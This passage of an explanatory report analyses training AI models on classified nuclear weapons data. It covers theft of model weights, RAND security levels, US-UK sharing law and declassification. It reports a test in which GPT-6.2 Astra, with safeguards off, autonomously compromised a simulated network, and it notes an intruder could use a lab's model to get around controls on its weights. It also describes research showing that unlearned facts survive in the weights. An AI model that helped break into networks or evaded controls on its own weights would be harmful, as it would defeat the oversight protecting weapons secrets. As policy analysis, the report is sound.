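Khlaaf is especially concerned about models that run in the companies' own clouds, while Mehta was discussing military copies in secure data centers. Khlaaf's argument is too broad for the system at Los Alamos, where a secret in a prompt goes to the laboratory's own computer and does not have to reach OpenAI. But she is right that expertise matters, because several barriers depend on company staff recognizing secrets that nobody has told them about.

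Mehta's confidence depends on the government building the system properly, and the government has failed at this before. File labels at Los Alamos did not stop Wen Ho Lee from moving more than 800 megabytes of weapons files, about 20 times the size of a 40-megabyte adapter.

Mehta is still probably right that a secret is more likely to reach the wrong user inside the secure system than to reach the company. The user only has to ask for it, while a leak to the company requires someone to carry a file, a log or an idea out of the system. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave German the example of an Iraq analyst asking a shared model for the real names of American agents in Asia. Raymond's company prepares files for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial reason to worry about training, but the example is sound. In a weapons laboratory, an engineer working on one warhead might ask about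 another. Training a separate adapter for each program would reduce this risk, but it would also remove many of the connections between programs that make training on the whole archive attractive.

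## What a stolen model would be worth beside the Khan network's documents

Someone who stole the weights of a model trained on classified nuclear weapons data would at once have everything it had memorized, and could question the copy in private for years. No public report describes such a theft, but nuclear weapon documents have reached the black market before. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a smuggling network that sold Libya centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The network also gave Libya papers describing a nuclear weapon.

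### Two shopping bags of papers

Libya received the Khan network's documents in late 2001 or early 2002 and surrendered them after renouncing its weapons program in December 2003. Warrick and Slevin reported in The Washington Post (*Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China*, 2004) that the documents came in two plastic bags from an Islamabad tailor's shop, one holding drawings and the other instructions. Some sheets were smudged or handwritten, and a person familiar with the documents called them "copies of copies of copies". China had given the design to Pakistan in the early 1980s.

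Experts disagree about whether the set was complete. Robert Kelley, one of two weapons engineers the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent to inspect Libya's weapons work, calls it complete in a study published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023). Albright (2008) calls it "nearly complete" in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*. Warrick and Slevin's sources said a few key parts were missing. The network may have lost them or held them back to get more money. Libyan scientists told inspectors that they had not studied the papers seriously and did not know anything was missing.

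Nobody has said publicly whether the weapon would have worked. According to Kelley, the inspectors had one day with the drawings before the United States and Britain took them away. The inspectors concluded that the drawings were consistent with a nuclear weapon but that the IAEA could not model whether the weapon would work. Their security obligations also prevented them from confirming or denying that the drawings were accurate.

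### Why Libya had no weapon

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) concludes that Libya could not design or manufacture weapon components, and reports that inspectors found no sign of work on a weapon. The IAEA's 2004 report of the same title calls it "surprising" that Libya had not even assessed the Khan network's documents, given how much effort it was putting into enrichment.

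Libya also had no material for a bomb. It owned 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate but had enriched none of it. The network supplied the first centrifuge documents and parts in January 1991, but Libya did not run a centrifuge of that type successfully until 2000, after the network had sent 20 assembled ones. A United Nations embargo caused some of the delay. Libya then ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a later type, but the parts that arrived included none of the rotating ones.

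Libya had gained just as little from other technical documents. In the 1980s it obtained two boxes of microfiches with detailed designs for four nuclear facilities, including a plant for extracting plutonium. The IAEA found no equipment or buildings for any of them. American intelligence agencies correctly identified most of Libya's equipment but misjudged what the country could do with it. They estimated that Libya could produce enough uranium for a warhead as early as 2007, which inspections showed to be unrealistic.

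So a detailed set of weapon documents is not enough to make a weapon. But Libya is a poor test of how much such documents help, because it never tried to use them. Albright told the Post that the same design would be highly useful to Iran and North Korea, which were also customers of the network and had stronger nuclear programs.

### The Tinner files

In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, suspected members of Khan's network. According to Albright, the files included designs for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the one in Libya's papers. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs.

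Libya said it had received its weapon documents only on paper. The Tinners' designs were digital, which worried the IAEA more because digital files are easier to use and pass on. The Swiss cabinet decided in November 2007 to destroy the files, and the IAEA oversaw the work. By then it was probably too late to contain the designs. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* says investigators had reportedly also found the advanced design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities.

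The Swiss government had not destroyed all of its own copies of the Tinner files. In December 2008 some turned up at the federal prosecutor's office, according to GPDel, parliament's intelligence oversight committee. TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that these included 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, and that the government later destroyed them too. A stolen weights file would be just as easy to copy, and the government that lost it would not know which computers to search.

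### What written information leaves out

Experts told the Frontier Model Forum that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. They were discussing theft from civilian facilities, so their judgment applies best to terrorists. A government with its own enrichment plant may already have that access, but it still needs factories that can make precise parts and a way to find out whether its weapon works.

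In a 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. Weapons designers told them that judgment took years to develop under experienced colleagues and that computer codes did not replace it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if governments stopped designing weapons for long enough, the skill could die out and nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the work, even with the old documents.

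They also pointed out that the Soviet Union and Britain both took longer than the Manhattan Project to test a first bomb, even though the Soviet Union had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both countries had to build reactors and plutonium plants, which would have taken years even if their designers had known everything.

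Other researchers doubt that tacit knowledge is such a high barrier. R. Scott Kemp argued in *International Security* in 2014 that many countries had developed basic centrifuges with small teams and little or no foreign help, so a determined group can apparently work out the missing skills. Kemp's evidence concerns enrichment, not weapon design. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accepted that better computers and commercially available parts could make it easier to reinvent a weapon.

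The best-known evidence on design is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory ran from 1964 to 1967. The laboratory hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. Three took part, though only two worked at any one time. The laboratory judged their design credible.

The experiment showed that a few capable physicists could get far in designing a weapon without access to secrets, but not that they could have built it, because they made no parts and never had to obtain nuclear material. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test in writing, and weapons experts at the laboratory sent back the result it would have given. A small country would have had to do those tests itself. A thief might hope that a stolen model could take the place of those experts.

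### Why a model might be worth more than documents

If an engineer working for one of the Khan network's customers did not understand a drawing, the only people who could explain it were in Pakistan or China. Warrick and Slevin's sources said that notes in the bags suggested China had advised Pakistani scientists for several years after handing over the design. A model can explain a term, translate a passage, and adjust its answer to what the user already knows.

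A model might also connect facts from different reports. The papers in the bags described one finished weapon, but a laboratory archive also records failed experiments, rejected materials and repairs. Someone whose part keeps cracking would learn more from forty years of reports about cracked parts than from a drawing of a sound one. Retrieval software can also find such reports, but the thief would need the archive as well as the software.

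A model trained on the whole archive could weaken the argument about tacit knowledge. Some of what seems tacit is scattered across letters, test logs and training notes that nobody has time to read together, and the model could learn it from them. But a model cannot learn what nobody recorded. If a machinist judged a surface by touch and wrote only "acceptable" in the log, the model could not learn from that entry how to judge the surface.

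### Why it might be worth less

Documents are easier to trust than a model. A drawing usually has a date, a revision number and a signature, and gaps in a numbered series can reveal that something is missing. The IAEA suspected that Libya's microfiches were incomplete because the numbers on the two boxes were not consecutive. A model's knowledge has gaps too, but nothing marks where they are, and the model may invent the contents of a missing page when asked about it.

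Small errors add up when a project needs many facts. Suppose a thief wants to build a copy of the Corrin Point lighthouse and needs 40 measurements. If the model gives each one correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

On average, two of the measurements would be wrong, and the thief would not know which ones. Someone with a complete set of drawings would have this problem only if the drawings were wrong.

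Yet a thief with the weights has ways to find errors that an ordinary user lacks. One is to ask the same question many times. If the model gives 214 as the number of steps in the lighthouse in only 100 of 1,000 answers, but gives no other number more than 20 times, then 214 is a good guess. If the base model is openly released, the thief can also ask it the same questions. A number that the trained model gives often and the base model does not probably came from the archive.

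These checks catch random mistakes better than consistent ones. If the archive contains an old report that wrongly gives 241 steps, or if the model has confused Corrin Point with another lighthouse, the model may give the same wrong number every time. The thief would then need independent evidence, such as the height of the tower. For a weapon, that evidence comes from physics calculations and experiments, so the people best able to check a stolen model would also have the least need for it.

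### Who would gain most

A terrorist group would probably gain little of use from a stolen model. It would have no nuclear material, no good way to check the model's answers, and no factory to make the parts. Documents would be of limited use to it for the same reasons. A stolen model could help it understand public information, but commercial models can already do that.

A country with enriched uranium and competent engineers, but no tested weapon, could gain far more from a stolen model. Its physicists could reject some of the bad answers and use the good ones to avoid dead ends. For its first weapon, it might still prefer the Khan papers, because one consistent design is easier to follow than thousands of separate answers about many different weapons. The papers would stop helping once the country ran into trouble, and the model would then be more useful.

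An established nuclear power such as Russia or China would have no use for an old Chinese design. It has its own test data and simulation codes, and could use them to check much of the model's output about physics. It would probably be more interested in what it could learn from the model about the American arsenal, such as which parts age badly and how confident the laboratories are in each warhead. Even imprecise answers could be valuable. A spy agency that learns engineers worried about a component for a decade can act on that without knowing the component's dimensions.

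A stolen model's value depends as much on its training data as on how well it memorized that data. A model trained on maintenance records might be very useful to an established nuclear state but of little help to a new one.

### One file to steal

Spreading the laboratories' secrets over millions of documents at several sites partly protects them. Training a model on such documents puts some of their contents into one file, which a thief could carry out on a pocket-sized drive. The thief would then have an incomplete and unreliable copy of the archive.

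*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes unreleased model weights as high-value targets for countries that are behind in AI. A version of a company's best model trained on classified nuclear data would attract thieves who want the nuclear secrets as well as thieves who want the model itself. The article also warns that networks with no outside connection can still be hacked, and that each additional partner gives attackers another way in.

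Isolation does not stop people who are allowed inside, as Wen Ho Lee showed when he copied weapons files at Los Alamos. The staff who run a model must be able to copy its weights to load them, back them up and move them between machines. The laboratory could require two people to approve each copy, disable the ports on most computers, and keep the file encrypted except while the model is running.

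The best-known guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organization RAND published in May 2024. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's assumed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
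| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state hacking agency | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by such an agency | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years and government help. A nuclear-trained model would need level 5 because a foreign government might well make stealing it a top priority. A classified laboratory network already has some of the required features, such as isolation and vetted staff, but it may not meet the whole standard, which also covers threats such as tampering with hardware before it arrives.

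AI companies have since used these levels in their own policies. In February 2025 Google DeepMind began recommending security levels based on RAND's for models with certain dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable model at the time, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic said it did not design these protections to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

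Limiting the rate of outgoing data works well for large files. At one megabit per second, transferring the 130-gigabyte copy of Chandler's largest model would take about 12 days, which gives a security team time to notice. A 40-megabyte adapter would take just over five minutes. The adapter is useless without its base model, but a thief could legally download Chandler's. If the base model were a closed commercial one, the thief would have to steal it too, perhaps from the company's network instead of the laboratory's.

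### AI models that break into networks

RAND set its budgets when serious hacking required skilled people. In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a test of whether AI models could do such hacking alone. The target was a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its design had passed a security review, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

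OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts, with no human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth attempt, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

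The test conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still said organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

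The $50 attempt would fit within the budget RAND assigned to an amateur, which suggests that money and staff are becoming a poor measure of what an attacker can do. A state agency that once had to choose a few top-priority targets might be able to attack many at once. The test does not make RAND's levels obsolete, though, because amateurs cannot get a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that lacks safeguards, and a real company would probably have people watching.

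The test also did not show that a model could reach a classified network with no outside connection. The result matters more for the systems around such a network, including the company computers that hold the base weights and the unclassified machines where laboratory staff prepare software. Attackers have used surrounding systems like these to get into isolated networks. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is thought to have arrived on a USB drive, and its developers had to plan the attack in advance because they could not count on controlling the malware once it was inside.

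An AI agent could adapt to whatever it found. It would need a powerful computer, which would normally be hard to smuggle into a weapons laboratory. But a laboratory that runs a capable model on its classified network has already installed both the computer and the model. If that model can run programs and open files, an intruder or a disloyal employee might be able to use it to search for a way around the controls on its own weights.

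## Sharing a trained model under the US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement

Britain is probably the only country that could lawfully get a copy of a model trained on classified nuclear weapons data from the United States. The two governments have exchanged warhead design information since 1958 under the Mutual Defense Agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), the United States has no agreement as comprehensive with any other country. The people who apply the Mutual Defense Agreement are used to sending documents, parts and materials, which they can examine first, but they cannot examine a file of model weights in the same way.

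### What the two countries exchange

Article II of the original text, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), provides for two kinds of information exchange. The governments share whatever they jointly decide is necessary for five purposes, which include defense planning, assessing enemies' nuclear capabilities and designing military reactors. Each government also shares information about nuclear weapons if it decides, after consulting the other, that the information is necessary to improve the recipient's ability to design, develop or make them. Other articles cover naval reactors, nuclear materials and non-nuclear parts. Article V bans the transfer of nuclear weapons.

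Much of the technical exchange happens in joint working groups. In Hansard's *Joint Working Groups*, a defence minister listed 16 of them for Parliament, including nuclear warhead physics, computational technology and nuclear weapon code development. The groups met 181 times in 2001, about two-thirds of the time in the United States. When the warhead physics group met at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) in October 2000, all three American weapons laboratories sent people. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes the exchange as still running mainly between those four institutions. It also describes the W93, a possible new American warhead, as "separate but parallel" to Britain's own replacement warhead, so AWE would obviously be interested in a model trained on W93 data.

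The groups on computing and weapon codes would be the natural place to discuss AI. The Department of Energy's fact sheet lists modeling, design and information technology among the areas of cooperation. Neither the fact sheet nor the 2024 amendment to the agreement mentions AI or the transfer of a trained model.

### What changed in 2024

The 2024 amendment removed an expiry date that applied only to Article III bis, on materials and equipment, as the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* makes clear. People often describe this date as the expiry date of the whole agreement. The 2014 version had required the United States to supply enriched uranium "prior to December 31, 2024", according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

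Under the 1958 text of the agreement, either government can end information exchange with a year's notice, but only at the end of a five-year term. The 2024 amendment didn't change that clause. If earlier amendments didn't either, the next opportunity to end the exchange is August 2028. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) keeps the secrecy rules in force after termination but doesn't require either side to return information, so Britain could presumably go on using a model it already had.

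Because the agreement no longer needs renewing, Parliament also loses a regular opportunity to scrutinize it. In the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), Joe Pitt-Rashid of the Ministry of Defence told members of the House of Lords that much of the amendment was "housekeeping". He agreed to stop using the word after Lord Boateng asked whether it fitted the loss of that opportunity. The governments can settle details in separate "implementing instruments". They would probably use one to share a model, and Parliament might never see it.

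### What American law requires

The Atomic Energy Act bans exchanging Restricted Data with other nations except as section 144 allows, according to the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*. Section 144, printed in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, allows sharing weapon design information only if the other country needs it to improve its weapons capability and has already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons."

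The section doesn't define "substantial progress." Congress added the requirement on July 2, 1958, one day before the two governments signed their agreement. Britain clearly met it, having tested its first atomic weapon in 1952 and a thermonuclear one more recently. The requirement is meant to avoid creating new nuclear powers, but it also reserves the most help for countries that have already made that progress largely without it. France would presumably qualify too, but Pitt-Rashid said its cooperation with the United States was much less deep.

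The two governments also need an agreement for cooperation under section 123 that sets out the terms, duration and scope of the cooperation. The President must determine that the cooperation will promote the common defense and security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to it. The ally must also be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defense.

The President then sends the agreement to Congress, which has 60 days of continuous session to review it. The agreement can take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution to block it. President Biden submitted the latest British amendment on July 29, 2024, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-156* (2024) records. It took effect on November 14, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

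The President has delegated the section 144 powers over military cooperation to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, who can approve exchanges within an existing agreement without repeating these steps for every document. They could probably approve sending a model to Britain without going back to Congress if they found that Britain needed the information in it.

### The narrower deals with NATO and Australia

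NATO members get atomic information under a different part of section 144, which does not require recipients to have made progress in developing nuclear weapons. In August 2026 the President approved sharing such information with Finland and Sweden, neither of which has nuclear weapons, according to the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on Provision of Atomic Information to Finland and Sweden* (2026).

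The NATO agreement, published on the Dutch government's website (Overheid.nl, 1965), allows sharing for four purposes: defense plans, training, assessing enemies, and making delivery systems that fit the weapons. It does not allow sharing to help an ally improve its own weapons. Within each country, only people working on the relevant NATO missions may see the information. Section 144 lets NATO members have some design information, because an engineer fitting a bomb to an aircraft needs certain facts about the bomb. But a model trained on a whole weapons archive would go far beyond that. A retrieval system limited to approved planning documents would fit the agreement better.

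The agreement with Australia covers nuclear-powered submarines. *Cooperation Related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Australian Submarine Agency, 2024) bars Australia from using the information it receives for any nuclear explosive device, or for research on one. It also excludes important information about enriching uranium. Some naval reactor information is Restricted Data, so a model trained on reactor records could in principle go to Australia, but only if its training data excluded weapons and enrichment records.

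The Australian agreement deals with trained models better than the British one does, although its drafters probably did not have AI in mind. Its conditions apply to any information that "results from or is derived from" what the parties share, which would cover an adapter or a distilled copy. The 2024 amendment to the British agreement uses similar words for inventions and publications, but not in its article on passing information to other countries.

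### Why weights fit the rules badly

An official who reviews a report for AWE can remove a page, black out a number or refuse to send it. Suppose reviewers would clear 99% of the reports in an archive, and a laboratory trains a model on 1,000 of them chosen at random. The chance that all 1,000 are fit to send is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. On average the model would have trained on ten reports that Britain should not have. It may have memorized nothing from them, but the laboratory could not easily prove that, and removing their contents from the finished weights would be uncertain.

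After more than 65 years of exchange, the American archives presumably hold many British papers. The agreement lets each government specify which categories of people may see the information it has provided. An American laboratory that trained a model on its whole archive might therefore break a British restriction before sending the model anywhere.

If a US model were trained on British information, the United States would need Britain's permission to share it with a third country. Under Article VII, the recipient of information may pass it to another country only if the supplier has already shared it with that country, or could lawfully do so and has consented. Even a few British reports in the training data could let Britain block the sharing of an otherwise American model.

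Article VII's rule for mixtures applies only to materials. If American uranium has lost its identity by being mixed with British uranium, Britain may send some of the mixture abroad as long as it keeps an equivalent amount. This works because one kilogram of uranium can replace another of the same kind. It would not work for information, because keeping one secret at home does not offset sending a different one abroad.

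### Four ways to share a model

The United States could give Britain the model's weights, run the model on an American computer to answer British questions, train a separate model on documents that both countries hold, or exchange only adapters.

| Option | What crosses the border | Who can audit it | Does a closed base model need its vendor's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer the weights | Everything the model has learned | The United States before the transfer, mainly Britain afterwards | Yes, unless the license already allows it |
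| Answer queries | Questions and answers | The United States, with Britain seeing its own exchanges | Probably, if the license limits who may use the model |
| Train on shared documents | Possibly nothing new | Both countries | Yes, if Britain receives a copy |
| Exchange adapters | Small files trained on chosen documents | Both countries | Yes, if Britain lacks the same base model |

**Transferring the weights** would give Britain the most freedom. AWE could query the model without revealing its concerns to the United States, which matters to a government that insists its deterrent is independent. The United States could test the model before the transfer, but it could not monitor it afterwards without British cooperation or be sure of getting every copy back.

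Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that much of the agreement's value came from having "distinct scientific communities" that could challenge each other. If scientists at AWE and Los Alamos relied on the same weights, they might make the same mistakes, so their reaching the same result would be weaker evidence that it was right.

**Answering queries** would keep the weights in the United States. It would also fit the agreement's wording, because the definition of classified information includes "services". American officials could restrict subjects, keep logs and cut off access. Reviewing the answers would take a lot of work, though. If 200 British engineers each asked 30 questions a day, and a reviewer needed two minutes per answer, the review would take

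200 × 30 × 2 = 12,000 minutes

or 200 hours a day, enough to occupy 25 full-time reviewers. Britain might dislike the arrangement more than the United States would. A series of questions about one aging component would tell the Americans a good deal about a British warhead, and Britain would depend on a service that another government could switch off.

**Training on shared documents** would restore the document-by-document review that ordinary training loses, because both countries would agree on the collection first. Each country could then train its own copy and run the same tests. The collection might be large enough to be useful. If the working groups held 200 meetings a year for 40 years and each meeting produced 50 pages (a guess), it would have 400,000 pages, compared with about 300,000 in Sandia's first set for Chandler. The model would lack whatever the two countries have never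 shared, which may include what each most wants to know. It could still connect old papers in ways that neither government had considered, so they would need to review its answers too.

Sharing a model this way would complicate patent rights. If British staff make an invention using American information, Britain must give the United States the US patent rights to it, and the same applies in reverse. With a model trained on both countries' reports, nobody might know whose information had led to the invention. The amended agreement lets the governments settle some intellectual property questions separately, but not in ways that contradict this rule.

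**Exchanging adapters** would let the laboratories send less at a time. They could train one adapter for each working group, using only documents cleared for that group, and AWE could load it into its own copy of the base model. Either side could ask the same questions with and without the adapter to see what it had added. Each adapter would still mix together everything in its training set, and someone who loaded two at once might get answers that neither group had cleared. The base model must also contain no nuclear secrets. If Los Alamos trained the adapter on a model that did, the adapter might not work properly with AWE's copy, and sending the underlying model would share those secrets too.

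Training on shared documents looks like the best place to start, because officials could approve all the training data. Adapters could then add newly cleared subjects. Transferring a model trained on a whole American archive would be the hardest option to justify, since someone would have to determine that Britain needed all of it.

An openly released base model would make every option except queries much simpler, since AWE could download its own copy. The license might still be an obstacle. Meta's usage policy for Llama 3 bans military and nuclear uses, although Meta announced an exception for American national security agencies in November 2024. The developer of a closed model may not want a foreign government to hold its trade secrets.

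The Mutual Defense Agreement does not clearly remove the need for an export license. It covers technology "subject to either Party's export control requirements" and has each government apply its own internal processes. American policy on exporting model weights has also changed quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with easier terms for close allies. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Sharing the model through queries might avoid exporting its weights, but the answers could still contain controlled technology.

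### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article I of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly, and from helping any state without nuclear weapons to make them. Critics have long argued that the Mutual Defense Agreement violates the treaty. Twenty-seven members of the UK Parliament signed a motion against extending the agreement permanently, alleging that it breached both Article I and Article VI, which requires negotiations toward disarmament (UK Parliament, *Mutual Defence Agreement*, 2024).

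Critics argue that a country which supplies designs, parts and nuclear material is indirectly supplying the weapon, which Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans. Pitt-Rashid answered that the treaty bans transfers of weapons and explosive devices, and the agreement doesn't provide for any. The government has the better case on the wording. The treaty's ban on assistance covers only help to states without nuclear weapons, and Britain is a recognized nuclear-weapon state. A model would be another form of the design information that Britain already receives, so sharing it would add little to the critics' case under this article. Giving the same model to Australia or Finland would be very different, because the ban on assistance covers help to states like them.

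Article VI is a more serious problem. Lord German asked what Britain had done for non-proliferation in the previous ten years, and Pitt-Rashid offered to write to him with the details. Nuclear-weapon states can argue that Article VI requires them to negotiate but does not stop them from maintaining their weapons in the meantime. But building a model to preserve design knowledge for decades would suggest that they expect to keep those weapons for a long time. The model could also make disarmament easier to reverse, if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right that weapons design skills are lost when people stop using them.

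In 1994 Congress amended section 144 to let the United States share Restricted Data with another nation when this is necessary to verify a treaty. Under that amendment, the United States might be able to share, even with Russia, a small model trained only to help inspectors confirm that a warhead had been dismantled.

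## Unlearning experiments and whether trained weights could be declassified

A laboratory that wanted to give a university a model trained on classified nuclear data, or run it on an ordinary office network, would first need to have the model declassified. No public source reports that anyone has tried to declassify model weights. Officials wrote the declassification rules for facts and documents, and the rules depend on separating the two.

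### How Restricted Data is declassified

Section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Department of Energy to determine "from time to time" which Restricted Data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". If the information relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons, the department must decide jointly with the Defense Department. The President decides if they disagree.

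The Department of Energy uses "declassification" in two senses. Officials declassify information when it no longer needs protection. They declassify a document, or any other "matter", when it "no longer contains or reveals classified information". The director of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides whether to declassify information, using the same seven criteria as for classifying it. The department records these decisions in its classification guides, which it must review at least every five years. Authorized reviewers use the guides to decide whether particular documents can be declassified.

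Suppose the lighthouse authority decides that its lamp oil consumption is no longer secret but the number of steps at Corrin Point still is. A 40-page inspection report mentions both. The reviewer reads it line by line, checks each fact against the classification guide, blacks out the number of steps, "214", and releases the rest.

Under the regulations, no date or event can declassify Restricted Data without "positive action by an authorized person". Members of the public can propose that the department declassify a fact, and can ask it to review many kinds of document. But it does not accept requests to review weapon designs and blueprints that contain only Restricted Data, so an outsider probably could not force a review of weights trained on them.

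Congress requires reports that identify each inadvertent release of Restricted Data in the previous quarter, under a law printed in the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*.

The regulations could change during a model's lifetime. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would have made them expire after five years unless the department extended them. It withdrew the rule in July after objections, but a companion proposal remains, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

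### Why one secret can hold back the whole file

The reviewer of the lighthouse report can find the secret, remove it and confirm that it is gone. All three steps are difficult with a weights file because a fact has no particular location in it. A reviewer could set some of the weights to zero, but the model also uses those weights for grammar, arithmetic and thousands of other facts.

Officials would have to release a model's weights as a whole file. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on reports containing 5,000 secret facts, and officials later declassify 4,999 of them. They could release nearly all the text of the reports, but the weights would stay classified if the model could still reveal the last fact, and probably also if nobody could tell whether it could.

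For documents, the regulations suggest avoiding this problem by putting the Restricted Data in a separate classified addendum when the author wants to make as much as possible public. An adapter is much like an addendum, but the laboratory has to choose to use one before training starts. Otherwise it would have to remove the Restricted Data from the weights afterwards.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning means training or editing a finished model to remove particular knowledge. Engineers usually start with a "forget set", which covers what the model should lose, and a "retain set", which covers what it should keep. One common method, gradient difference, trains the model to minimize

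L = −L(forget) + α L(retain)

Each L on the right is the average penalty for predicting that set badly, and α is the weight given to the retain set. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model becomes less likely to answer "214". The second term stops the model from getting worse at everything else.

Other methods scramble the model's internal calculations when it processes the forbidden subject, or train it on wrong answers. *K-Bench* (2026) also describes methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene only while the model is running, for example by altering its inputs. These are no use for declassification, because anyone who received the weights could run the model without the intervention.

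A crude unlearning method can leave a clue to the answer it suppresses. Suppose a model that had never learned the number of steps would give every number from 200 to 229 a probability of about 3%. If unlearning lowers the probability of 214 to one in a million and leaves its neighbors at 3%, the gap reveals that 214 is the secret number. Some methods are instead designed to make the model equally unsure of all the possible answers.

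Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition that avoids this problem. Unlearning has removed the answer to a question only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. In the lighthouse example, the authority would have to end up with the same weights, apart from chance, if the lighthouse had 215 steps. This is probably the closest mathematical equivalent of a document that no longer "contains or reveals" a secret.

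### Hidden facts and removed facts

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning meets anything like that standard. They mainly used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, from the same family as Chandler's early base models. They divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157, applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four, and then tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that should not help anyone guess the others, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so if the model got better at the fifth group, the information must still have been in its weights.

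The retrained model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy it would have had without unlearning on facts from its original training. This held for all three methods tested, provided the unlearning did little damage to the model's other abilities.

The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions were multiple choice. Suppose the original model scored 75% on questions with four options. Recovering 88% of that would mean a score of 66%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model would have recovered 41 of the 50 points that reflect knowledge, or 82%, which is still most of them.

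The results were more encouraging for facts added later. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birthdays and then tried to remove them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which may be little more than guessing, since a model never trained on the birthdays could reach 31.2% accuracy. The third method's recovery rate was still high. A weapons laboratory would also add its secrets to a finished base model, so this test may be more relevant. But it used only one dataset, and continued pretraining on a large archive could make information harder to remove than fine-tuning on a list of birthdays.

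Another of their experiments shows why a low score is poor evidence that facts have been removed. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, the successive stages of its calculations. They then applied unlearning to only the second half, which left the stored facts in place. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining soon brought it back to 83%.

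A foreign intelligence service could attempt something similar with a released model by retraining it on weapons facts the government has declassified. Every later declassification would give the service more material for trying to recover the remaining secrets.

### Distilling an unlearned model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried moving the wanted abilities into a new model. In one experiment, they trained a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, then tried to remove its ability in Korean. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" on the English alone.

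The bilingual model was first trained to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When both were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so its weights still held a lot of Korean that could not be detected from its outputs.

Starting from random weights worked better. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and trained a new model on its outputs. The new model relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as the oracle. Training a whole new model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

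damaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

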